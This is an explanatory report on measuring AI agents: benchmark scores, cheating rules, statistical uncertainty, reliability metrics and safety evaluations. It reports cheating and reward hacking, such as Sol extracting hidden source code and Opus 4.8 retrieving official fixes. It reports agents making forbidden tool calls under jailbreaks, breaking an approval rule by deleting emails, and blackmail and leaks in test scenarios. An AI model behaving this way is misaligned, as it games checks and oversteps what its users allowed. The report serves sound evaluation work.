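GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable 5 by 0.6 points on Terminal-Bench 3.0 but trails it by 7.2 points on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard of October 2026, 37.3% to 44.5%. Version 4.0 also changed the tasks, so it is unclear from the totals how much of the difference came from the new limits.

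*Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that Terminal-Bench temporarily removed an agent called OB-1 from its leaderboard because the agent's developers had used the wrong time limits. They resubmitted with the correct limits, and OB-1 came first again.

Token limits matter for reasoning tests too, because a model that reaches the limit while it is still thinking can't give an answer. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and scored 12.4%, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion and scored 53.9%. Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded the maximum response length, and the maintainers hadn't switched on the setting that raises it to 128,000 tokens. Its score may therefore be too low, though it would need another 41.5 points to match Opus 5. The later Sonnet 5.5 used 19.4 billion tokens and scored 61.8%, so heavy token use doesn't always mean a low score.

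Effort settings also complicate the comparison. Most entries on the leaderboard ran at "max", but others ran at "xhigh" or "high", and one company's "high" may not mean the same as another's. Epoch AI adds that some harnesses adjust the effort automatically, in ways a tester can't correct.

### What counts as a success

When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026, the result depended on how METR scored runs where the model cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one run, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

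| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | |

The same runs can give different success rates depending on how the tester scores cheating. Suppose an agent attempts 20 long tasks, solves eight honestly, fails four and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 67% if they discard those runs, and 80% if they count cheating as success.

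Each rule depends on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to solve the task honestly, although it never had to try. Discarding the runs is fair only if the model cheats about as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. In Sol's case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is one reason the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to pass by any means.

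The rule determines whether Sol ranks above or below Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon was earlier estimated at 16 hours or more. The Decoder points out that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so even that estimate was at the edge of what the suite can measure. METR doesn't consider any of Sol's three figures robust. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different testers could find different rates.

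Testers can also try to prevent cheating. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and develops its own model, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes. In 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs, the model had retrieved the official fix instead of working it out. After Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The order didn't change, but the gap between the two models grew from 12 to 19 points.

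Terminal-Bench has allowed agents to use the internet since version 3.0, but tells them not to look for solutions to the tasks. Its maintainers describe this instruction as surprisingly effective. Reasoning tests that allow web search, as some versions of Humanity's Last Exam do, also risk letting models find the answers online.

Refusals also lower scores. Terminal-Bench's maintainers list them among the main remaining errors in version 4.0, and a refused task appears to score zero, just as a failed one does. Each task that a model always refuses would then lower its score by 1.5 points. A company that made its model more cautious about security work could lower the model's rank without making it less capable. The same can happen on a reasoning test if a model refuses a chemistry question that looks dangerous.

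### Faulty tasks and faulty questions

The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of these tasks as suspicious. After AI agents examined the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its advice to use it. The true share could be higher, because the reviewers looked only at flagged tasks.

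Some of the faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct work because it lacks details that the instructions never mention. Others check too little and raise scores by accepting unfinished work. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have benefited from lax tests, guessed what the hidden tests required or, as Cursor found with Opus 4.8, retrieved the original fix.

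OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified earlier in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the other 362. The problems known to be faulty alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

Reasoning benchmarks don't clearly have fewer errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because a problem can need a correction without being broken. Humanity's Last Exam has also been revised, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a refined set of 1,000 questions for it alongside the original 2,500.

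Errors in agentic benchmarks take more work to fix than errors in reasoning benchmarks. Testers can correct a wrong answer key and regrade the old answers, but after correcting an agent's instructions or environment, they have to run the agent again.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides a direct test of whether repairing faulty tasks changes the ranking. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that nine of the 28 faulty tasks relied on outside software that had changed since the tasks were released, and eight gave too few resources for at least one valid approach. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but the tests checked for the output of a different database system.

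In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents before and after the repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, which they describe as stable. The correlation would be about the same if twelve agents had each moved two places and the other seven had kept their ranks. The faults barely affected the overall order, but a two-place move could still matter to someone choosing among the top three.

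### How much of a gap could be chance

Even with flawless tasks and identical conditions, 66 tasks are a small sample. By Anthropic's figures, Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 66.4% to 57.9%. If each model had one outcome per task and the two sets of outcomes were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.664 × 0.336 / 66 + 0.579 × 0.421 / 66) = 0.084

or 8.4 points, about the size of the gap itself. The 95% confidence interval would run from an 8-point lead for Astra to a 25-point lead for Opus 5.5. Small reasoning benchmarks have the same weakness. A model that gets half of FrontierMath's 43 hardest problems right has a standard error of 7.6 points.

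Assuming independence overstates the uncertainty in the difference between the models, because both attempted the same tasks and often fail the same ones. A paired comparison accounts for this overlap by counting only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails. In the example below, agent A passes 44 of 66 tasks and agent B passes 38. The last column gives the probability that two equally good agents would have a split at least this uneven on the tasks where their results differ.

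| Tasks only A passes | Tasks only B passes | Standard error of the gap | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 | 8.5 points | 38% |
| 9 | 3 | 5.1 points | 15% |
| 6 | 0 | 3.5 points | 3% |

The totals are the same in every row, but only the last row is good evidence that A is better. Readers can't distinguish the three cases if a leaderboard shows only totals. Li and colleagues use pairing to compare one agent under different limits on the length of its record. They calculate the change in success rate on each task, then repeatedly resample the tasks to see how much the average change varies.

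Repeating the runs reduces a different source of error, the luck in a single attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured it with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run chosen. Setting the models' temperature to zero didn't remove the variation.

The published scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 seem to average several runs. A single run of the 66 tasks can't produce a score of 66.4%, but 219 successes in 330 runs can, and Terminal-Bench's standard command runs each task five times. Its own leaderboard gives Opus 5.5 64.8% ± 3.1 and Astra 58.2% ± 2.8, with margins that reflect the variation between runs. If these are 95% margins, as their size suggests, the gap is 6.6 ± 4.2 points, so Opus 5.5 in Claude Code is very probably better than Astra in Codex at these 66 tasks.

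Whether it would also be better at other tasks of the same kind is less certain. For n tasks drawn at random from a larger body of work, with k runs each,

variance of the score = (B + W/k) / n

where B is the variance in the success rate from task to task, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. The margin for Opus 5.5 implies a W of about 0.08 and a B of about 0.15. Its standard error would then be 5.9 points with one run per task, 5.0 with five and 4.7 with an unlimited number, when only B/n is left. Pairing helps here because it cancels the difficulty that both models share.

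The tasks aren't a random sample either. Contributors propose them, reviewers select them, and maintainers remove those that the latest models always solve. Formulas for sampling error don't account for these choices, or for a difference in harness or memory that favours one model in every run.

Close scores also make first place unstable. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first in its own runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The gap between first and third is about two tasks. When several models are this close, the top one probably ranks first partly by chance.

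### What a ranking has to report

Before anyone can interpret a difference between two scores, they need to know:

- The exact version of the benchmark, which Harbor recommends that developers cite, and any tasks the testers left out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models. Omitting 23 problems can change a score of 70% by as much as 3 points.
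- The harness and its version, the tools it offers, the effort setting, and how much of the earlier reasoning it retains.
- The limits on memory, time and tokens, and whether the system stops a run as soon as it exceeds them.
- Whether agents could use the internet, and how the testers counted cheating, refusals and crashes.
- The number of runs per task, and whether the margin of error covers the choice of tasks or only the variation between runs.

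Results for each task and run would be more useful still, because readers could compare models task by task, exclude tasks later found to be faulty, and apply their own rules for cheating and refusals. Rankings should also include cost. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 58.2%, but the full set of runs cost about $600 for Sol and $3,300 for Astra.

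## Measuring whether an agent is dependable enough to leave alone

Suppose two agents each have a pass@1 of 70% on the same ten tasks. The first always solves the same seven tasks and fails the other three, while the second has a 70% chance of solving any task on each run. The first agent's pass^8 (the probability that all eight runs of a task succeed) is 70%, while the second's is 0.7^8, or about 6%.

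The first agent is easier to deploy on recurring work. The owner of a server can give it the seven jobs it always completes and leave the other three to a person. The second agent may fail any job on any day, so somebody has to check every run. The first agent loses this advantage if the owner can't tell in advance which kind of job a new one is. If a quick test can identify failed runs, the second agent is better because only it benefits from retries.

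Testers can see the difference by sorting tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does. With five runs per task, the first agent would solve seven tasks in every run and never solve the other three. The second would typically solve two in every run and the other eight in only some.

### Twelve measures instead of one

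Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which judge equipment by more than its average performance. The Princeton University team divides reliability into consistency (whether the agent behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it copes with changed conditions), predictability (whether its confidence indicates when it has failed) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how badly). The main measure of consistency is

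outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly. The first agent above scores 1 and the second 0.16. The team makes only five runs per task, which flatters inconsistent agents. The second agent would score 0.33 on average, because short series of runs often come out more one-sided than the true odds.

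| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, as a share of the longer sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by the mean |
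| Robustness | Faults, environment, prompt (three measures) | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
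| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity on tasks with a violation |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability.

To measure robustness, the researchers made tools time out or return errors, changed field names and date formats, and had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times with typos and abbreviations. After each run, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the records for violations, such as opening a customer's account without verifying who was asking.

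### Two years of new models

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 other airline tasks that contained errors. They conclude that reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several stronger models, which the tracker doesn't cover.

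These are three of the tracker's 15 agents:

| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Highest reliability | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The overall score is a poor basis for comparing progress in reliability with progress in accuracy. Robustness makes up a third of the score and had almost no room to rise, because even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 on it. An agent can also score well on outcome consistency by failing consistently. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on that measure and the most accurate 0.85, although an agent that reliably succeeds is far more useful than one that reliably fails. pass^k distinguishes the two because it counts only successes.

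Predictability accounts for nearly four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between those two agents. However, the Brier score can rise with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at judging when it will be right. An agent that always reports 100% confidence, for example, gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Some of the gain in reliability may therefore be the gain in accuracy counted again.

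The individual measures support the paper's conclusion better. With five runs per task, an outcome consistency of 0.85 means that some tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others, from 16% of tasks if they all split 3–2 to 23% if they all split 4–1. The preprint understated agents' consistency because an error in the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. A task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36.

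Agents took similar types of action from run to run, but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways. When the instructions were reworded, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy. Some rewordings may have made tasks easier. In one published example, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version names Paris.

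Most agents scored close to 1 for coping with faults, but the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the harness injects a fault into 20% of calls, then retries each failed call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. The agent would see only about 2% of calls fail (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

### Knowing when it has failed

An agent that reliably flagged its own failures would need much less supervision, but calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which runs to check. Another agent with the same success rate reports 95% confidence after every success and 30% after every failure. Its calibration score is lower, at 0.88, but a person who checked only the low-confidence runs would catch every failure.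 The second agent also has the better Brier score, 0.97 compared with 0.79 on a scale where higher is better.

Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated, though most agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved less, and on GAIA it stagnated or got worse. It rose in recent models on τ-bench, but for most of the 15 models, selecting runs by confidence was still no better than selecting them at random. Faulty tasks can also distort these measures, since an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

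*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to CORE-Bench v1.1 and found the opposite problem. In each of the benchmark's 39 tasks, an agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper by running the paper's code. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. None did better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. Their confidence tracked the number of errors their commands had produced, but that number was not correlated with success.

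If the average confidence is 32.1%, at least 36% of runs must have had a confidence below 50%. Sending those runs to a person would therefore have wasted a lot of time on correct work and might not have caught the failures. Because agents were overconfident on one benchmark and underconfident on another, an owner needs to test such a rule on the work the agent will do.

### Is reliability just accuracy under another name?

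An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, so making agents more accurate might eventually make a separate measure of consistency unnecessary, but only at very high accuracy. For an agent with average accuracy a, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², which is 0.16 at 70% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Nadgir and colleagues found that more accurate agents were also more consistent, but at a 93% success rate much of that follows from this lower bound.

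Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. At 70% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anything from 0.16 to 1, so it is worth measuring. At 99% accuracy, measuring it adds little, and the owner mainly needs to know what the agent does in the 1% of runs that fail.

People also disagree about whether an agent should take the same steps every time. An agent that knows several ways to do a task may cope better when one fails, and a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be useless. The tracker's scores suggest that an agent can vary its steps and still get consistent results. The most accurate agent has the second-lowest score for keeping its actions in the same order, but the second-highest outcome consistency and the best safety score. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want to leave out the score for action order,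 but a stable order still helps anyone who has to audit the runs or undo their effects.

The test conditions could also favour some agents. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which probably made those agents more consistent than in ordinary use. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults. The researchers also used only one harness per benchmark.

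### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. The first might be charging customers the wrong amount, while the second might be making mistakes that take seconds to fix.

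Averaging safety with the other dimensions would hide even more. If it were one of four equal parts, a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 would lower the overall score by only about 0.02, and a modest gain in consistency would offset that. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint that any decline violates. Even the separate score can look too reassuring. The most accurate agent on the tracker broke a rule in about 1% of tasks, but its safety score rounds to 1.00.

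*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) measures risk with the same product of probability and severity, but warns that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. If 99 violations cost $10 each and one costs $1 million, the average is about $10,010, almost all of it from a single event that a test may never include. The Princeton scale can't represent such a difference because it counts the worst violation only four times as much as a minor one.

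Separate minimum scores avoid some of these problems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes setting a minimum for each measure before the runs begin. A good result on one measure then can't make up for a bad result on another, and nobody can adjust the standard after seeing the scores.

### What a clean record can't rule out

If an agent attempts Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks five times each and commits no violations in the 330 runs, the 95% upper bound on its true violation rate is 0.9%, assuming the runs are independent. With a true violation rate of r, the chance of 330 clean runs is (1 − r)^330, which falls to 5% when r is 0.9%. The rule of three, a common statistical shortcut, puts the bound at about 3/n for n clean runs.

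*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers an informal rule that lets an agent act alone after people have approved ten of its actions without finding a fault. By the same formula, an agent that meets this rule could still have a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

| True violation rate | Clean runs needed to rule it out | Chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | almost 100% |
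| 0.1% | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1% |

An agent with a violation rate of 0.1% would more likely than not commit a violation within 1,000 jobs, but 330 clean runs are far too few to rule out that rate. Ruling it out takes 2,995 runs if none has a violation and about 4,700 if one does.

Even the 0.9% bound is too optimistic here, because five runs of one task aren't five independent samples of an agent's work. Suppose 1% of real jobs contain a trap, such as a misleading folder name, that always makes the agent delete the wrong files. The chance that 66 randomly chosen tasks include no trap is 0.99^66, or 52%, and repeating the tasks doesn't change it. If the agent instead had an independent 1% chance of a violation in every run, the chance of seeing no violations in 330 runs would be only 3.6%. In the worst case, where all runs of a task end the same way,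 the test has only 66 independent results, and the upper bound rises to 4.4%.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes the same point about developers' safety reports, some of which count repeated attempts at a single task. It also warns that a reported rate of 0% may not mean zero violations if the report omits the number of runs and how the rate was rounded. For example, four violations in 1,000 runs is 0.4%, which rounds to 0% at the nearest whole percent.

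For rare violations, a single failure can be far more informative than hundreds of clean runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the two for a test of 520 trials, where the agent's violation rate is either one in 10,000 or half that. If all 520 trials are clean, the result favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.03, whereas one violation favours the higher rate by a factor of almost 2.

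Testers may also want to know how likely the next session is to bring a kind of failure they haven't seen yet. A standard estimate, the Good-Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 20 kinds of failure have each occurred once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) derives an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often testers look at the results. On records of agent sessions with 538 categories of failure, its bound was tighter than two bounds based on the Good-Turing estimate.

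All these calculations assume that the agent will meet the same conditions in use as in the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that audits don't check this assumption. The assumption clearly fails if people approved every action during the test and nobody does so afterwards. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that such a test measures the failure rate with human review, while the owner needs to know the rate without it.

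### Targets in safety-critical industries

The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying non-stop. Aviation therefore also relies on software that behaves the same way every time, analysis of how parts can fail, and tests in extreme conditions. Aviation also sets stricter targets for more serious failures, and nuclear regulators estimate the probability and consequences of possible accidents.

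A company could accept a misnamed file in 1% of runs but require that an agent delete customer data in no more than one run in a million. It could never confirm the second figure with a benchmark of 66 tasks. Safeguards can help if they fail independently. If an agent tries to delete the wrong database once in 1,000 runs and a separate check misses one in 1,000 of those attempts, the deletion goes through once in a million runs. But Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents running on the same model tend to fail together, so the company can't simply multiply the two rates if the check is a second copy of the agent's model.

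Industries with good safety records count how much work a system has done as well as how often it has failed. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with tests of self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's only 58, but Waymo's rate was 0.083 times per 1,000 miles and Zoox's was 0.593. Reports of agent incidents rarely include the equivalent of mileage, such as hours of work or number of tool calls, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

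Evidence about an agent can also go out of date quickly, because a change to the model, prompt or tools may change how it fails. A server's owner who gives an agent 20 jobs a day would need five months of clean, independent runs to rule out a violation rate of 0.1%. If the developer replaced the model during that time, the owner might have to start again.

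## How agents behave in long unsupervised runs

Neither a model's rate of refusing harmful requests in conversation nor its capability score has turned out to be a good guide to how it behaves as an agent. Relying on these existing scores would be quicker, though, and few owners would wait five months to find out whether an agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 jobs.

### Refusing in conversation and refusing in action

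In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave each of five openly available models 384 harmful requests in plain conversation and 384 matching requests with tools. The requests concern finance, healthcare, education and law, and the tools are for placing trades, fetching patient records or changing grades. The harness records the tool calls but doesn't carry them out. A program marks a call as unsafe if, for example, it asks for protected data or leaves out a required approval.

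| Model | Refused in conversation | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call on requests it had refused in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |

Llama and Qwen refused about equally often in conversation, but Qwen made almost twice as many unsafe tool calls. Across the five models, the rank correlation between refusing in conversation and avoiding unsafe calls is −0.1, so a model's rank in one setting doesn't predict its rank in the other. Five models are too few to show that this holds generally. The wording may also matter, because the requests in the tool-use setting mention the tools explicitly.

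Command R's rate is low, but it seems to be safer mainly because it calls tools less often. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with Llama's 83%.

The same problem affects a larger study of leading models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models in February 2026 with requests for data the agent was not allowed to use. Most requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to break its rules. The table shows the share of runs without a forbidden call under three sets of standing instructions.

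| Model | Neutral instructions | Instructions stress safety | Instructions encourage tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

A few sentences of instructions change how the models rank. GPT-5.2 ranks second when the instructions stress safety and fifth when they encourage tool use. DeepSeek V3.2 ranks last under neutral instructions but second when the instructions encourage tool use, because for some reason it then used tools less.

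Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs under neutral instructions. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement about which calls are allowed. That may be too harsh, since making no call is the right response to a forbidden request. It would help to know how often Claude used its tools on legitimate requests.

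Models sometimes refused in writing but also made a forbidden tool call in the same run. When the instructions encouraged tool use, this happened with 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals, compared with 7% of Claude's. In some of these runs, the model may have looked at the data before deciding to refuse, but it had still accessed something it shouldn't have.

Looking for a cause, Gupta and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal, which was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring this pattern to its strength in conversation prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models stopped calling tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also found that the internal link between written refusal and tool use is partial and varies between models.

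### Rules that get lost in a long history

The tests above are short. Gupta and colleagues grade a single response, and Cartagena and Teixeira allow up to ten turns. Benchmarks that use more realistic software often have short tasks too. OS-Harm, for instance, tests safety on the same desktop as the original OSWorld, and *ANCHOR* (2026) criticises it for using tasks that an agent can finish within 15 steps.

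*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on more than 350 tasks with a real browser, shell, file system and messaging platform. On the tasks it classes as safety-vulnerable, the rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, even harmless requests led to unsafe behaviour in at least half of these tasks. The tasks were built to contain a hazard, so these rates don't show how often agents behave unsafely in ordinary work.

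To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to run the same scenarios at different lengths. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran 180 scenarios with a four-turn limit and again with a ten-turn limit. In the category for errors that build up over several steps, the share of unsafe runs rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. But a program played an attacker in these scenarios, so the extra turns also gave the attacker more chances to succeed.

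*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that occurs without an attacker. In its example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting anything. The agent complies at first. After a long stretch of unrelated conversation, the user asks it to continue cleaning, and it starts deleting emails without approval.

Their benchmark, SCARBench, has 103 such scenarios. Each comes in four versions, with a short or long history, and with the rule either repeated in the latest request or stated only earlier. These are the shares of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule:

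| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
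| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5's violations rose only when the history was long and the latest request also left out the rule. A short safety test would have measured a violation rate of 1% and missed the problem. The table also suggests repeating the rules with every job as an easy precaution.

Llama-3.1-8B looks better than Qwen3.5-4B in the last column only because it completed far fewer tasks. With a long history and no reminder, it completed 28.5% of the tasks and broke the rule in 88% of those, while Qwen3.5-4B completed 78% and broke the rule in 40% of those.

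Real harnesses may lose more rules than this because they shorten long histories. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that a method designed to keep information relevant to the task can drop a safety rule that hasn't come up for hours. The survey of 40 benchmarks, whose search ended in March 2026, found none that tested for this loss.

### Whether safety follows capability

More capable models might still be safer overall, but Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried in *Safetywashing* that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They scored 26 chat models using the first principal component of twelve capability tests, then calculated the score's rank correlation with various safety benchmarks. For two common tests of "alignment", MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.62. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68,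 so these alignment tests were hardly distinguishable from capability tests. Both measure which answers are preferred by people or a model standing in for them, and competent answers are usually more popular.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on agent-safety benchmarks and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. Capability had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success on τ²-Bench's retail tasks but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in a set of fictional scenarios, so the more capable models tended to behave worse there. When the researchers extended the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, too small to distinguish from zero.

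The safety benchmarks also disagree with one another. All the scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer or more accurate.

| Model | Recognises unsafe behaviour in records (R-Judge) | Ignores instructions planted in its data (InjecAgent) | Doesn't complete harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
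| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Of the 18 models tested on all three benchmarks, a different one ranks first on each. Llama 3.1 8B scores best on AgentHarm, although it recognises unsafe behaviour barely better than chance. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it can't complete the tasks. More than half of the 40 benchmarks in the survey measure only unsafe behaviour, not whether the agent can do anything useful.

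Small samples can make such patterns look more orderly than they are. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between scores on AgentHarm and part of R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### A model that kept trying

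Most models in these studies are older or smaller than the ones that now work for hours at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when employees began using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model, which had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry, failed in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught, and the company paused access.

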